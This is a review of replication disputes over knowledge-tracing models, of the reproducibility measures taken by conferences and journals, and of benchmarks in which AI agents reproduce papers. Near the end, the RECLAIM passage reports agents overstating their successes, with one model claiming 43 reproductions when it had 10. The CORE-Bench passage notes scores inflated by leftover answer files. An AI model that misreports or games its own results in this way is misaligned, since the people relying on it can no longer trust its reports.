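Three teams re-examined the claim within about a year. Khajah and colleagues ran BKT on ASSISTments2009 with the same training and test students, and got an AUC of 0.73 instead of 0.67. They were not sure why, but they got close to 0.67 when they averaged the AUCs for the individual skills, whereas the published DKT code pools all the answers. Pooling gives a higher score on these data, partly because a model can raise its pooled AUC by predicting that some skills are easier than others. The best earlier result, 0.69, was also an average over skills, so the 25%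 gain probably compares two different measures.

The higher BKT score removes about a third of DKT's lead. Khajah and colleagues then extended BKT in three ways that other researchers had already proposed. The extended model accounts for forgetting, estimates each student's general ability, and groups similar exercises into skills. The forgetting extension alone raised the AUC on ASSISTments2009 to 0.83, because it gives recent answers more influence.

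| Data | Extended BKT | DKT |
|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments2009 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Simulated students | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| University engineering course | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Middle-school Spanish | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The first two DKT scores are the published ones, although the June 2015 version of *Deep Knowledge Tracing* gives 0.82 for the simulated students, which would put DKT narrowly ahead. For the other two data sets, Khajah and colleagues used their own DKT program after checking that its results were comparable to the published ones. Their work is an independent reproduction on the first two data sets, with a stronger baseline added, and a replication on the other two. They could not test the Khan Academy result because they did not get permission to use the data, even after one of DKT's inventors pleaded on their behalf.

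Wilson, Karklin and colleagues (2016), in *Back to the basics*, found a more serious problem in the original ASSISTments2009 file, a data leak that favours DKT over BKT. The file has one row for each skill that a question involves, so a wrong answer to a question about both fractions and percentages appears twice in succession. DKT reads all skills as one sequence, so it receives the answer in the first row just before it has to predict the second. BKT usually handles each skill separately, so the first row doesn't help it predict the second.

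Wilson and colleagues reproduced the published score of 0.86 with their own recurrent network, but only when they left the duplicates in. Without the duplicates, DKT had no advantage over item response theory (IRT), a method from the 1950s that predicts success from the student's ability minus the question's difficulty. An extended version of IRT, which assumes that related questions are similarly difficult, had the best AUC on all three of their data sets.

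That comparison was not entirely fair to DKT. On the two larger data sets, training DKT on individual questions took too much computation, so it received only the broader topic of each question, while IRT received the question itself and the extended version of IRT received both. The result on ASSISTments2009 is more convincing because the team could give DKT the individual questions there, and this made its predictions worse. Most of the team also worked for Knewton, an adaptive-learning company that supplied one of the data sets, and other researchers cannot check that data set.

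The third team, Xiong and colleagues, also found the duplicates. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (Padi, Morampudi and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the duplicates lowered DKT's AUC from about 0.86 to between 0.73 and 0.75. Khajah and colleagues got a similar AUC of 0.73 for standard BKT, but they used a different version of the data, so comparing the two results doesn't show which model is better.

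The duplicates also cast doubt on the 0.83 for extended BKT, which is probably too high. It is well above the scores that later studies report for any model on data without duplicates. Khajah and colleagues used the data as Piech's team had prepared them and do not mention removing duplicates. An estimate of general ability draws on answers to all skills, so a duplicate could leak the answer into it. It is less clear how a duplicate would help the version that only adds forgetting.

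### Which data favour which model

By 2020, different papers supported DKT, BKT and IRT. In *When is Deep Learning the Best Approach to Knowledge Tracing?*, Gervet, Schneider and colleagues thought the 2016 studies had not settled which was best. Xiong's team had compared DKT only with standard BKT and PFA, which were weak baselines. The other two teams had used stronger baselines, but each had compared DKT with a different model on mostly different data.

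Gervet and colleagues therefore tested all three families of models on nine real data sets. Their best logistic regression starts from PFA and adds the student's ability, the question's difficulty, and the student's total numbers of right and wrong answers across all skills. It uses the logarithm of each count, so a second success matters more than a 52nd.

Logistic regression made the most accurate predictions on four data sets and DKT on the other five. Logistic regression did best on data sets of moderate size and on those with a very large number of answers per student. DKT did best on large data sets and where the precise timing of answers mattered most. The extended BKT of Khajah and colleagues was less accurate than both, and on large data sets it took days to train, while each of the others took under two minutes.

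The study is a conceptual replication of the claim that DKT beats simpler models, since it changes the data, the baselines and the implementations. It found that whether DKT wins depends on the data set. It is less certain which properties of the data matter than how the models scored, because nine data sets are few for working this out, and a large data set may also differ from a small one in its subject, students and software.

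BKT looks weak in other results too. In leap-kt, whose makers re-implemented published knowledge-tracing models and ran them under identical rules, BKT scored an AUC of 0.765 on Algebra2005. DKT scored 0.815 on the same data set in the pyKT comparison. The two projects split the data in similar ways but used different programs, so the gap of 0.05 is only approximate.

### A student's first attempts at a skill

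In 2021, Zhang and colleagues concluded that neural networks outperformed BKT and PFA partly because they made better predictions when a student was just starting a skill. Zhang, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *A Case Study Reexamining the Cold-Start Problem in Knowledge Tracing Models*, repeated the analysis on FoundationalASSIST, a public data set of answers that students gave on the ASSISTments website between 2019 and 2024.

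This direct replication followed the 2021 procedure as closely as possible. The researchers chose the four most practised skills and kept students with at least eight attempts at a skill, which left 4,743 students. They split the data by student into five folds, then trained the three models from the 2021 study (BKT, PFA and a neural network called DKVMN) and added DKT. Two of the replication's five authors, Zhang and Baker, had also worked on the original study.

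| Model | 1st attempt | 2nd | 3rd | 5th | 8th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BKT | 0.482 | 0.659 | 0.688 | 0.712 | 0.741 |
| PFA | 0.498 | 0.657 | 0.688 | 0.705 | 0.737 |
| DKT | 0.635 | 0.698 | 0.717 | 0.738 | 0.760 |
| DKVMN | 0.633 | 0.702 | 0.717 | 0.737 | 0.759 |

The pattern from 2021 recurred. The neural networks led by about 0.14 at the first attempt and by about 0.02 at the eighth.

BKT and PFA have no information about a student who has not yet practised the skill, so at the first attempt each gives all students the same prediction and could hardly do better than guessing. BKT's score is slightly below 0.5, probably because when the more successful students are in the test fold, the model is trained on less successful ones and predicts lower scores. The neural networks could use the students' answers on other skills. Their early lead therefore shows the value of that information,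 and a simple model that received it might do just as well.

Zhang and colleagues also conclude that the early attempts largely explain the networks' better overall performance, but their own figures make this doubtful for the new data. Students made about 30 attempts per skill on average, so the first two attempts account for less than 7% of the answers. Yet over all attempts, DKT led BKT by about 0.04 on fill-in-the-blank questions, which make up most of the data. The explanation may fit the older data better, because students in those exercises could move on after three right answers in a row, which made early attempts a larger share of the answers.

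The replication also compared the models by question type, which the older data did not allow. All four models did best on fill-in-the-blank questions, with AUCs of 0.74 to 0.81, and worse on multiple-choice questions, with AUCs of 0.65 to 0.71. Students can guess more easily on multiple-choice questions, which may make their answers harder to predict. DKT and DKVMN outperformed BKT and PFA on every question type.

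ASSISTments reports that the makers of the new FoundationalASSIST dataset tested four large language models on it in 2026. The models predicted students' answers hardly better than a baseline and overestimated the students' performance.

### The many versions of ASSISTments2009

The ASSISTments team later published a corrected file without the duplicates, but researchers still use different versions under the same name. *When Knowledge-Tracing Rankings Depend on Available History* (Saputra, 2026) compared the corrected file with a copy from a public online repository. Of the 4,148 students in both, 817 had different sequences of answers. The copy also lacked 15 students and had about 8,800 fewer answers with a skill label. Saputra could not determine the cause, partly because the copy does not identify the individual questions.

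Padi and colleagues started from the uncorrected file and removed the duplicates themselves. They also left out the smaller sub-questions that guide students through a problem, and students with fewer than 20 answers. The resulting versions differ greatly in size:

| Version of ASSISTments2009 | Students | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Piech and colleagues | 15,931 | 526,000 |
| Wilson and colleagues | 4,097 | 346,740 |
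| Corrected file, answers with a skill label | 4,163 | 283,105 |
| Public copy checked by Saputra | 4,148 | 274,331 |
| Padi and colleagues | 2,062 | 241,212 |

Duplicates probably explain why the first version has so many answers, but not why it has almost four times as many students as any other version. Gervet and colleagues mention that DKT's inventors misunderstood the data format, which may explain the extra students.

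Some of these differences matter much more than others. Saputra trained a recurrent network and an improved PFA on the public copy and again on the corrected file. The network's AUC fell from 0.749 on the copy to 0.732 on the corrected file, and PFA's fell from 0.714 to 0.695, but the network's lead stayed at about 0.04. This comparison is rough because the test students were not the same. Duplicates are more harmful because they help some models and not others.

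Padi and colleagues checked their own earlier work and found that duplicate answers in the data can strongly affect a model. One input to their model was the share of correct answers among the student's last ten. On the first copy of each answer, this input alone predicted success with an AUC of 0.674. On the duplicate copies, where the last ten answers already included the one to be predicted, the AUC was 0.965. After rebuilding the data, they withdrew several conclusions.

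ASSISTments asks authors to cite the exact web address of the 2009 data so that others know which version they used, but the address doesn't show what they did to the data afterwards.

### Comparisons with equal information

The finding that neural networks that read a student's whole history beat standard BKT and PFA has replicated well, even on data without duplicates, but their lead is much smaller than in 2015. On the public copy of ASSISTments2009, Saputra's network had an AUC of 0.747, compared with 0.698 for PFA and 0.675 for the better of two BKT models. Even this lead over BKT may be overstated, because Saputra used the same four parameters for every skill instead of fitting them separately for each skill.

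Standard BKT and PFA receive only the student's answers on one skill. To find out whether the network's design matters, researchers have to give the rival models the same information as the network. Saputra took a first step by adding the student's right and wrong answers on other skills to PFA, which raised its AUC from 0.698 to 0.714 and closed about a third of the gap to the network.

Padi and colleagues compared DKT with XGBoost, a program that combines hundreds of small decision trees, and tested how the information each received affected the results. XGBoost normally received 13 inputs, including the difficulty of the question, the time since the student last practised the skill, and the student's response times. In one test, they limited XGBoost to inputs calculated from each question's skill and whether the student answered correctly, which is all the information DKT normally receives.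 In another, they gave DKT all 13 inputs.

| Information | Model | ASSISTments2009 | ASSISTments2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills and answers only | DKT | 0.720 | 0.700 |
| | XGBoost | 0.717 | 0.697 |
| All 13 inputs | DKT | 0.723 | 0.708 |
| | Logistic regression | 0.754 | 0.756 |
| | XGBoost | 0.786 | 0.777 |

The two models were practically equal when given only skills and answers. In an earlier version of the paper, Padi and colleagues had claimed that XGBoost was 7.7 to 9.7 points better than the neural networks. They withdrew that claim and now attribute the advantage to the extra information.

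The results with all 13 inputs are harder to interpret. DKT gained almost nothing from the added inputs, which helped XGBoost greatly. This could be a real weakness of the network, but Padi and colleagues tuned none of the models and added the new inputs to DKT in a very simple way. One input, the time the student spent on the current answer, is also unavailable when a tutoring system must make its prediction. Without it, XGBoost's AUC falls only slightly, to 0.775 and 0.771.

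The lack of tuning may also explain why AKT lost to DKT by 0.017 on ASSISTments2009 in this comparison, after beating it by 0.031 in the pyKT comparison. AKT lost even though it also received the identity of each question. Padi and colleagues wrote their own versions of both networks and gave them the same standard settings, whereas the pyKT team searched for the best settings for each. The data also differed, so the result is weak evidence against AKT, but it shows that the ranking of two well-known models on a well-known data set can change when another team rebuilds the comparison.

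Saputra examined the order of the answers using three separate samples of students from ASSISTments2015, a later data set from the same website. In the first sample, the improved PFA could not be fitted, so Saputra excluded the result. In the second, a recurrent network with the full history beat the improved PFA, which had only counts. This repeated the 2009 result on new students.

For the third sample, Saputra fixed the procedure in advance and let every model use the same earlier answers, either the last one or the last 20. One logistic regression used only counts of right and wrong answers. A second also used the result of the latest answer, the latest result on the current skill, and how long ago that was. The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for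 a wrong one).

| Model | Last answer only | Last 20 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, counts | 0.1779 | 0.1767 |
| Logistic regression, counts and order | 0.1779 | 0.1739 |
| Recurrent network | 0.1800 | 0.1751 |

With 20 answers, the network beat a simple model that used only counts, but lost when that model had three more inputs describing the order of the answers. The simple model's lead was only 0.00125 (95% interval 0.00008 to 0.00243). The interval covers only the choice of test students, and Saputra trained the network with a single seed.

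The conditions may also have favoured logistic regression, because the models trained on only 2,800 students, and Gervet and colleagues had found that logistic regression does best on datasets of moderate size. The network improved more than either of the other models when the history grew from one answer to 20, so it might have performed best with a longer history. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that logistic regression is generally better, though it is good evidence that much of the network's earlier lead came from the order of the answers.

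Saputra also cites a 2026 replication package by Polydoros, which compares BKT, PFA and neural networks on the 2009 and 2015 data. These recent studies all use data from ASSISTments, so agreement between them does not show that the results hold for other software or subjects. The nine data sets of Gervet and colleagues are better evidence of whether results generalize, but their study did not include the newest networks.

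Most of these comparisons also use training and test students from the same period. *Concept Drift Detection for Knowledge Tracing* describes an earlier study by Lee and colleagues in which BKT's predictions were generally stable from year to year but could worsen when the student population changed suddenly. The paper proposes running the same test on other well-known models over a longer period. A flexible network's predictions could worsen more than BKT's if it has learned patterns specific to one group of students, and its advantage on a random split would then be a poor indication of its value in a classroom.

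## Calls for replication and the response of conferences and journals

Replications like those of the dropout and knowledge-tracing models are rare, although researchers have asked for more of them for years. *Revisiting the Replication Study Design Used in Computing Education Research* (Garcia, Lovellette and colleagues, 2026) counted replications at five computing-education conferences and journals and compared the result with an earlier count by Hao and colleagues. *Evaluating the Impact of Data Augmentation on Predictive Model Performance* (Švábenský, Borchers and colleagues, 2025) counted reproductions and replications at LAK, the learning-analytics conference.

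| Venues | Years | Papers | Repeat studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing education, five venues | 2009–2018 | 2,269 | 54 (2.4%) |
| The same five venues | 2019–2025 | 2,516 | 63 (2.5%) |
| LAK | 2020–2024 | 379 | 7 (1.8%) |

The true numbers are probably a little higher, because both teams searched for words such as "replicate" and would miss repeat studies described in other terms. But the share in computing education has barely changed. Between 2019 and 2025, 147 papers in that field encouraged others to replicate their work, more than twice as many as reported a replication.

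More than half of the recent replications (35 of 63) came from teams that included an original researcher, up from a third in the earlier count. These teams confirmed the original finding in 29 of 35 cases, and unconnected teams did so in 17 of 28. The original researchers may know better how to run the study, or they may be less inclined to publish a failed replication.

### How the calls developed

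In 2007 Sonnenburg and colleagues urged machine-learning researchers to publish their software, and two years later Drummond argued against the idea. Database researchers were quicker to act, and by 2008 their SIGMOD conference was testing whether others could repeat the experiments in its papers.

Machine-learning conferences followed about ten years later. A workshop at ICML in 2017 inspired the first reproducibility challenge in 2018, in which volunteers tried to reproduce papers submitted to the ICLR conference. In 2019 NeurIPS, the largest machine-learning conference, ran its own challenge and added a code policy and a checklist. Since 2022, several position papers have argued that such measures are insufficient or address the wrong problem.

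Education researchers have often combined calls for replication with a demonstration. MORF's developers built a platform for replication, and Haim and colleagues tried to reproduce two years of EDM papers. Švábenský and colleagues had trouble finding a suitable LAK study to repeat. Of the 379 LAK papers, 371 shared no author with their team, and only 36 of those had open data. They chose a study that predicted students' long-term academic outcomes and obtained similar AUCs for its four models. They call this a replication, although they used the original data.

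### Why the calls recur

Garcia and colleagues received survey responses from 116 computing-education researchers. In their written answers, 58% mentioned the demand for novelty as an obstacle to replication. One respondent complained that reviewers ask "what's the novelty in this?" Respondents also wrote that replications are hard to carry out (30%) or bring little recognition from other researchers (24%) or employers (20%).

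The survey relied on volunteers, who probably care more about replication than most of their colleagues. Its question also counted classroom use of a published teaching method as replication, so not all of the 46% who answered yes had run a study.

Reviewers are only part of the reason replications go unpublished. The 29 respondents who gave details had carried out about 77 replications, submitted about 57 and published 47. About 20 were therefore never submitted, while about 10 were submitted but not published.

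Machine-learning researchers face similar incentives. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* notes that a repeat study proposes no new design, breaks no record and introduces no new data set. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) says that overturning a published finding takes much more evidence than publishing it did. Hicsonmez and colleagues report from their own experience that reviewers often reject simple methods for lack of novelty, even when those methods outperform existing ones. This gives authors a reason to make their methods more complicated, and therefore harder to repeat.

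A repeat study also takes a lot of work for what researchers gain from it. In computing education it may require a comparable course, new students and approval from an ethics board. One respondent pointed out that if it confirms the original result, much of the credit goes to the original team. If it does not, the researchers risk a dispute. Another respondent wondered whether people would see a contradictory result as "an insult to the original authors".

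Even researchers who accept these burdens may have nowhere to publish a correction. In *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) note that journal editors can attach a correction to a paper or retract it. The largest machine-learning conferences have no such procedure and cannot make authors withdraw a flawed paper after acceptance. Hicsonmez and colleagues cite a study that found a retraction rate of only 0.05% for papers on AI and machine learning.

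Critics post their criticisms on blogs and social media, where readers of the original paper may never find them. Doc2Vec, a 2014 method for turning documents into lists of numbers, has nearly 14,000 citations. Schaeffer and colleagues report that one of its two inventors has said publicly that the published results were not reproducible, but readers have to piece this together from comments scattered across the internet. In another case, a researcher found that a new optimizer had beaten a badly tuned baseline. He described the error only on Twitter because he thought other researchers would not value a paper about it. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that much of their evidence is anecdotal.

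### The NeurIPS code policy

NeurIPS introduced its 2019 policy to deal with missing code. The conference expected, but did not require, authors to release code if their accepted paper presented experiments with a new algorithm. They could release it as late as the deadline for the final version, so reviewers did not have to judge it.

In their description of the program, Pineau and colleagues report that the share of accepted papers with code rose from less than half in 2018 to 74% in 2019. The policy may not explain the whole increase. ICML, which encouraged authors to submit code and promised to take it into account, reached 67% in the same year.

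In a survey after the review period, reviewers reported in 5,298 responses that code was available, in 2,255 that they had looked at it, and in 1,315 that it had helped.

Researchers had objected that some data are confidential, that companies need to protect their software, and that few people can afford to rerun the largest experiments. Pineau and colleagues suggest that authors with confidential data add a test on public data. They point out that other teams reproduced the Go-playing program AlphaGo and the language model BERT within months of their release, although both needed enormous amounts of computation.

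### Checklists

The checklist is meant to prevent authors from leaving out details that a second team needs. Authors answer yes, no or not applicable to questions such as whether the paper describes the data split, the range of hyperparameters tried and the error bars.

In 2019, error bars were marked as not applicable on the checklists for 36% of submissions, although only 9% of submissions were mainly theoretical. Thirty-four percent of reviewers found the checklist answers useful. Pineau and colleagues did not know how accurate the answers were, and had no conclusive evidence that any part of the program had improved the papers.

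Coakley and colleagues later used their sample of 56,800 papers to test whether checklists had improved documentation. NeurIPS introduced its checklist in 2019, AAAI and IJCAI followed in 2021 and ICML in 2023, while ICLR has had only an optional statement since 2022. For each conference, they measured how quickly seven kinds of documentation were spreading before and after the change. Only 15 of the 35 trends became steeper, about as many as would be expected by chance. However, descriptions of hardware spread faster after the change at all five conferences.

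The overall result hides differences between conferences. At AAAI only one of the seven trends became steeper, but at NeurIPS five did:

| Share of NeurIPS papers with... | Change per year, 2014–2018 | Change per year, 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Open code | +5.0 points | +4.9 points |
| Open data sets | +2.8 | +1.6 |
| Data splits | +0.3 | +2.1 |
| Hardware | +0.8 | +11.7 |
| Software versions | 0.0 | +1.6 |
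| Experimental settings | −0.8 | +3.1 |
| Pseudocode (an outline of the algorithm) | −0.9 | +0.6 |

Five out of seven could also be due to chance, but the test may have missed real effects. If a policy raises sharing once, in the year it begins, the trends before and after can have the same slope. The 2019 jump in shared code at NeurIPS may be an example. Some trends also had to slow, since 91% of papers at the five conferences already used open data by 2024. The seven items do not include error bars, so the study cannot show whether checklists led authors to report random variation more often. The study does provide good evidence that checklists did not start the general improvement in documentation, which was under way years before they were introduced.

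### The reproducibility challenge

Participants in the reproducibility challenge choose a published paper, test its claims and write a report. Many have been students who did this as a course project, so the work counted towards their degree even if it was not novel. At NeurIPS 2019, participants signed up to reproduce 173 of the 1,427 accepted papers, and 84 reports went through review. The organizers did not calculate a success rate because most reports were too detailed to reduce to a single verdict.

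The challenge's organizers have since tried to make participation more rewarding. The best early reports appeared in the journal *ReScience*. In 2023 the challenge moved to *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a more prestigious journal, and in August 2025 it held its own one-day conference at Princeton. In 2026 it became an official track of NeurIPS.

NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* limits the track to papers that TMLR has already accepted. These papers appear in TMLR's proceedings, not those of NeurIPS. The call describes the arrangement as an experiment. Failed reproductions are welcome, but only of work published since 2025, so a new test of the 2015 claim for DKT would not qualify.

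*Reproducibility: The New Frontier in AI Governance*, cited here as *Reproducibility* (2025), calls the challenge a small initiative with few submissions compared with the main conferences. In 2019, for example, NeurIPS received 6,743 ordinary submissions. Volunteers could cover far more papers if software did the testing, and a community project described in Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* is trying to use AI agents to test the main claims of every paper at that conference.

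### Badges, registered reports and JAIR's mechanisms

Badges reward authors whose materials or results have passed a check. ACM's badges are the best known, and López-Moreno and colleagues cite a study of their effects. It found that papers that went through the checks were generally no more visible than others, but that materials were more likely to remain available in the long term when the paper had an "Artifacts Available" badge.

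Since 2025 the journal *IEEE Access* has also offered a "Code Reviewed" badge for code that runs and produces the output its authors describe. Code for a comparison that uses an untuned baseline or leaked test data could still receive the badge.

Registered reports address the fear that reviewers will reject a replication because of its result. Reviewers assess the plan before the researchers collect any data, and the journal can commit to publishing the study whatever the result. *Computer Science Education* published a special issue of registered replications in 2022. Four of the journal's 19 papers that year were replications, compared with two over the other six years from 2019 to 2025. Editors can evidently get replications by asking for them, but here the increase did not last.

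NeurIPS held workshops for preregistered research in 2020 and 2021, but these also remained small. Model comparisons on public data are awkward to preregister, because researchers could secretly run the experiment before submitting the plan. Using data that do not exist yet, such as next year's student records, would avoid this problem.

The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* (JAIR) combines four mechanisms, which Hicsonmez and colleagues summarize:

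- a reproducibility checklist
- structured abstracts, which set out the main components of a paper in a fixed form
- badges for sharing data or code and for independent reproductions
- reproducibility reports, in which researchers publish an implementation of an earlier JAIR paper and test its results

According to López-Moreno and colleagues, JAIR rejects submissions with an incomplete checklist without sending them to reviewers. The reports do most to counter the demand for novelty, because their purpose is to repeat earlier work, but they cover only JAIR's own papers. Neither group of researchers cites any measurement of the mechanisms' effects.

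### Conference tracks and listed topics

RecSys, the leading conference on recommender systems, has a separate track that lets reviewers judge repeat studies by criteria other than novelty. *First Call for Reproducibility Papers* (Mauro and Li, 2026) invites studies that test earlier work in other domains, on other data sets or against other baselines. Such tests suit a field with a history of weak baselines. The track also accepts new data sets and evaluation software, and its chairs may question authors about their materials during review.

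In 2026, RecSys narrowed its reproducibility track by excluding reflective papers and sending papers on methodology to the main conference. Raff and Farris had asked in 2022 for broader tracks that would include research on reproducibility itself, such as experiments on what helps people repeat a study.

ECIR, an information retrieval conference, encourages independent work through its reproducibility track. Its *Call for Reproducibility Papers* does not require a successful reproduction, but it excludes researchers who repeat their own experiments. Such a rule would have excluded more than half of the recent replications in computing education.

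EDM has no track for repeat studies, so they compete with ordinary submissions. EDM's *Call For Papers* for 2026 lists reproducibility as a topic, mentions replications with larger samples, in other domains or in more diverse contexts, and invites shared benchmarks and data sets. But it also says that full papers should describe "original, substantive, mature, and unpublished work", and a reviewer who takes "original" to mean "novel" could reject a careful replication. The topic list does not mention reproductions on existing data, the kind of study that uncovered the duplicate answers in ASSISTments2009.

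### The dispute over open code

Raff and Farris object that conferences have focused on code without testing whether this makes findings more reliable. They use "replication" for rerunning the original authors' code and "reproducibility" for reaching the same qualitative result independently. They consider a finding that can be replicated but not reproduced to be ineffective science at best.

Raff and Farris argue that shared code can do harm. If people have to rebuild a method to use it, only methods that others manage to rebuild will spread, so authors have to describe them clearly. Once the code is public, authors can leave awkward details out of the paper. Reviewers may run the program, see that it works and never check whether it does what the paper describes. Raff and Farris add that code is harder to read than a well-written explanation.

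One of their examples is Adam, an optimizer that many researchers have used with its default settings. It was simple enough for many teams to reimplement, but neither the paper nor the code explained where the defaults came from. Researchers in different areas began adjusting the defaults in different ways, which made later work harder to reproduce.

The Adam example shows that code cannot replace an explanation, but not that withholding the code would have produced one. Raff and Farris admit that they lack good evidence for this part of their argument and do not know how to test it experimentally.

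Raff's own attempt to reproduce 255 papers gives a reason for doubt, since he almost always failed when authors did not answer his questions. People who struggle with a method and get no reply are more likely to give up than to force a clearer description. Also, people discovered Raff and Farris's main example, the mismatch between word2vec's paper and its program, because they could read the program.

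Pineau and colleagues agree that published code may contain mistakes and that rebuilding a method from its description is valuable, but reply that having the code makes both checking and rebuilding much easier. Coakley and colleagues want sharing to be the default, with an explanation from anyone who cannot share. Raff and Farris's criticism is a good reason to ask authors for clear descriptions as well as code, but not to stop asking for code.

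Authors may also benefit from sharing code. Hicsonmez and colleagues found that papers with public code had, on average, more than twice as many citations as papers without it. The code may not be the cause, since stronger research groups may both share more code and attract more readers.

### A track for refutations

Schaeffer and colleagues want the main machine-learning conferences to create a track for papers that refute or criticize earlier ones. The track would accept failed reproductions and criticism of results that anyone can reproduce. As an example of the latter, several papers predicted that AI models would deteriorate quickly if developers trained them on the output of earlier models. The predictions relied on experiments in which each new model learned only from its predecessor's output. When other researchers mixed in real data, the models deteriorated little or not at all.

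Reviewers in the proposed track would judge whether a criticism is rigorous, constructive and important to the original paper's main claims. The original authors could respond, and the conference would link the criticism to the paper. Schaeffer and colleagues cite the NeurIPS track for data sets and benchmarks as a precedent. NeurIPS created that track because its ordinary review process gave researchers too little incentive to create data sets and benchmarks.

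One objection is that the main conferences already accept important refutations. In 2021, for example, Agarwal and colleagues won an award for re-examining more than 16 prominent papers on reinforcement learning and finding that many claimed improvements were not real. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that some of those papers were six years old by then, and that researchers had lost much time building on them.

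Critics also fear personal attacks and mistaken refutations. Researchers who disputed a defence against manipulated images, for example, later found errors in their own experiments and had to revise their claims. Review and a right of reply, neither of which a blog post offers, would reduce the risk of such mistakes. The track would also favour criticism of influential papers, so errors in ordinary comparisons might still go uncorrected.

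### Verification after publication

López-Moreno and colleagues propose attaching the results of repeat studies to the original papers. They object to separate tracks because someone reading the original may never learn that a repeat study exists.

Under one proposal, independent researchers choose a published paper and send the journal a report with their code, the claims they tested, their hardware and seeds, and the difference from the original results that they would accept. Reviewers decide only whether the evidence supports a badge. A paper can earn at most two badges, one for a repeat that uses the authors' code and one for a repeat with independently written code. This limit is meant to spread the effort over more papers. Negative reports are also reviewed, and the original authors can respond. If a negative report passes review, the journal links it to the paper and considers a correction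 or retraction.

Partial successes would earn no badge. This could discourage useful work, since the audit by Gundersen and colleagues showed that partial matches are common. The rule also fits poorly with model comparisons, where a second team may confirm the winner on one data set but not on another. López-Moreno and colleagues suggest starting with five to ten papers over six months, which would show whether anyone volunteers.

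### Checking results without the full code

Hicsonmez and colleagues assume that conferences will not make code compulsory, and propose two lighter checks during review. Authors would submit their software's training and testing logs, which reviewers would compare with the paper. Authors would also submit the model's predictions and the short program that calculates the scores, so that reviewers could recalculate the scores themselves. In a trial with five experienced reviewers, this second check took about five minutes for a simple program and 45 to 60 minutes for a longer one.

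The second check could have exposed some of the errors in earlier comparisons, such as MCRec's mixing of scores from different stages of training and the DKT comparison's use of two ways to calculate AUC.

Neither check would reliably reveal data leakage or a poorly tuned baseline, because the predictions and scores can be genuine in both cases. Hicsonmez and colleagues acknowledge that authors could also forge the files. They would let authors with private data ask for an exemption, and many studies of students could therefore avoid the checks.

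## Reproduction by AI agents

Few researchers have time to repeat other people's experiments, so several groups have tried giving the work to AI agents. An agent may rerun a paper's released code, or may have to rebuild the study from the text. The best agents now rerun working code reliably but still fail at most attempts to rebuild a whole study.

### From the paper to a score

Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, gave agents 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, with one published number to reproduce from each. One paper presents SharpZO, a method for adapting a model that matches pictures with text, and the number is its accuracy of 79.42% on a collection of satellite images. An attempt has four steps:

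1. The agent reads the paper and opens whatever code, data and trained weights the authors released. It has to work out which experiment and settings produced the number.
2. It installs the software, writes any missing code and fixes errors until the program runs.
3. It runs the experiment within a fixed allowance of GPU time.
4. It compares its score with the published one and reports whether it succeeded.

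An agent's own report is poor evidence of whether a reproduction succeeded. In 400 attempts, agents claimed 128 successes, but an audit found 73. MiniMax-M2.7 overstated its successes, claiming 43 when it had 10, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash understated them, claiming 19 when it had 27. For the audit, a second language model graded each attempt from its logs and output files, and gave no credit for numbers copied from the paper. Its verdicts agreed fairly well with those of human graders (an F1-score of 0.82).

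### Rerunning released code

*CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), the best-known test of rerunning code, uses 90 papers from computer science, medicine and social science. At the easiest of three levels, the agent receives the output of a finished run and only has to find the right numbers. At the middle level it receives a Dockerfile, and at the hardest only the code, the data and a file of instructions. Siegel and colleagues ran each program three times and used the results to estimate the range where a further run should land 95% of the time. An answer is correct if it falls in that range, and to pass a paper an agent must answer every question about it correctly.

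In 2024 the best agent solved 21% of the hardest tasks in CORE-Bench. The leaderboard *CORE-Bench Hard* now lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 78%, or 95.5% after people corrected grading errors, and marks the benchmark as solved. That run cost $87 for 45 papers, less than $2 each. The same model scored at most 42% with other control software, so a low score can result from the control software rather than the model.

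Shortcuts made some of the high scores too easy to get. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found shortcuts in 20 tasks, such as an answer left in a file from an earlier run, and errors in 15 tasks. The best agent still scored 100% on a corrected set of 39 tasks.

CORE-Bench includes only papers whose code Siegel and colleagues had already run successfully, usually with little random variation and always in under 45 minutes. Its scores therefore measure how well agents run working code, and cannot be used to estimate how many published papers have such code.

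### Rebuilding a study from its text

In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked agents to rebuild 20 ICML papers from 2024 without the authors' code. They call this replication, but it is independent reproduction when the agent uses the original data. They worked with the papers' authors to divide the task into 8,316 small items, and a language model marks each one. Some items cover details of the method and others cover results, such as whether one algorithm beats another. The best agent earned an average of 21.0% of the available marks, which does not mean that it reproduced a fifth of the papers.

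PaperBench Code-Dev, a cheaper version of PaperBench, grades only the code. *What Makes AI Research Replicable* (2025) explains that nobody has to run the program or check its results. Hicsonmez and colleagues give Paper2Code, a system that generates code from papers, a replication rate of roughly 45% on a public benchmark. That benchmark was probably Code-Dev, in which case the figure is a score for the written code rather than the rate at which it reproduced the papers' results.

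By October 2026 agents earned much more partial credit but still rarely completed a full reproduction. *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agent configurations on 93 tasks from 12 research areas. The best configuration earned 59% of the marks but fully reproduced only 14% of the tasks. On 71 of the tasks, no configuration achieved a full reproduction. Agents often built and ran a plausible model, but did worst at validating the results.

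RECLAIM separates papers by what their authors released:

| Released by the authors | Left for the agent to do | Papers reproduced by the best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | Run the evaluation | 14 of 34 (41%) |
| Code and data | Train the model and evaluate it | 9 of 33 (27%) |
| No code, but public data | Write everything from the text | 5 of 33 (15%) |

Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of the cost, so stronger agents would probably do better. Each agent tried each paper only once, so the gap between the first two rows could be due to chance. The most common mistake was writing the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Lack of computing time was rarely the problem, since failed attempts used only 29% of their allowance on average.

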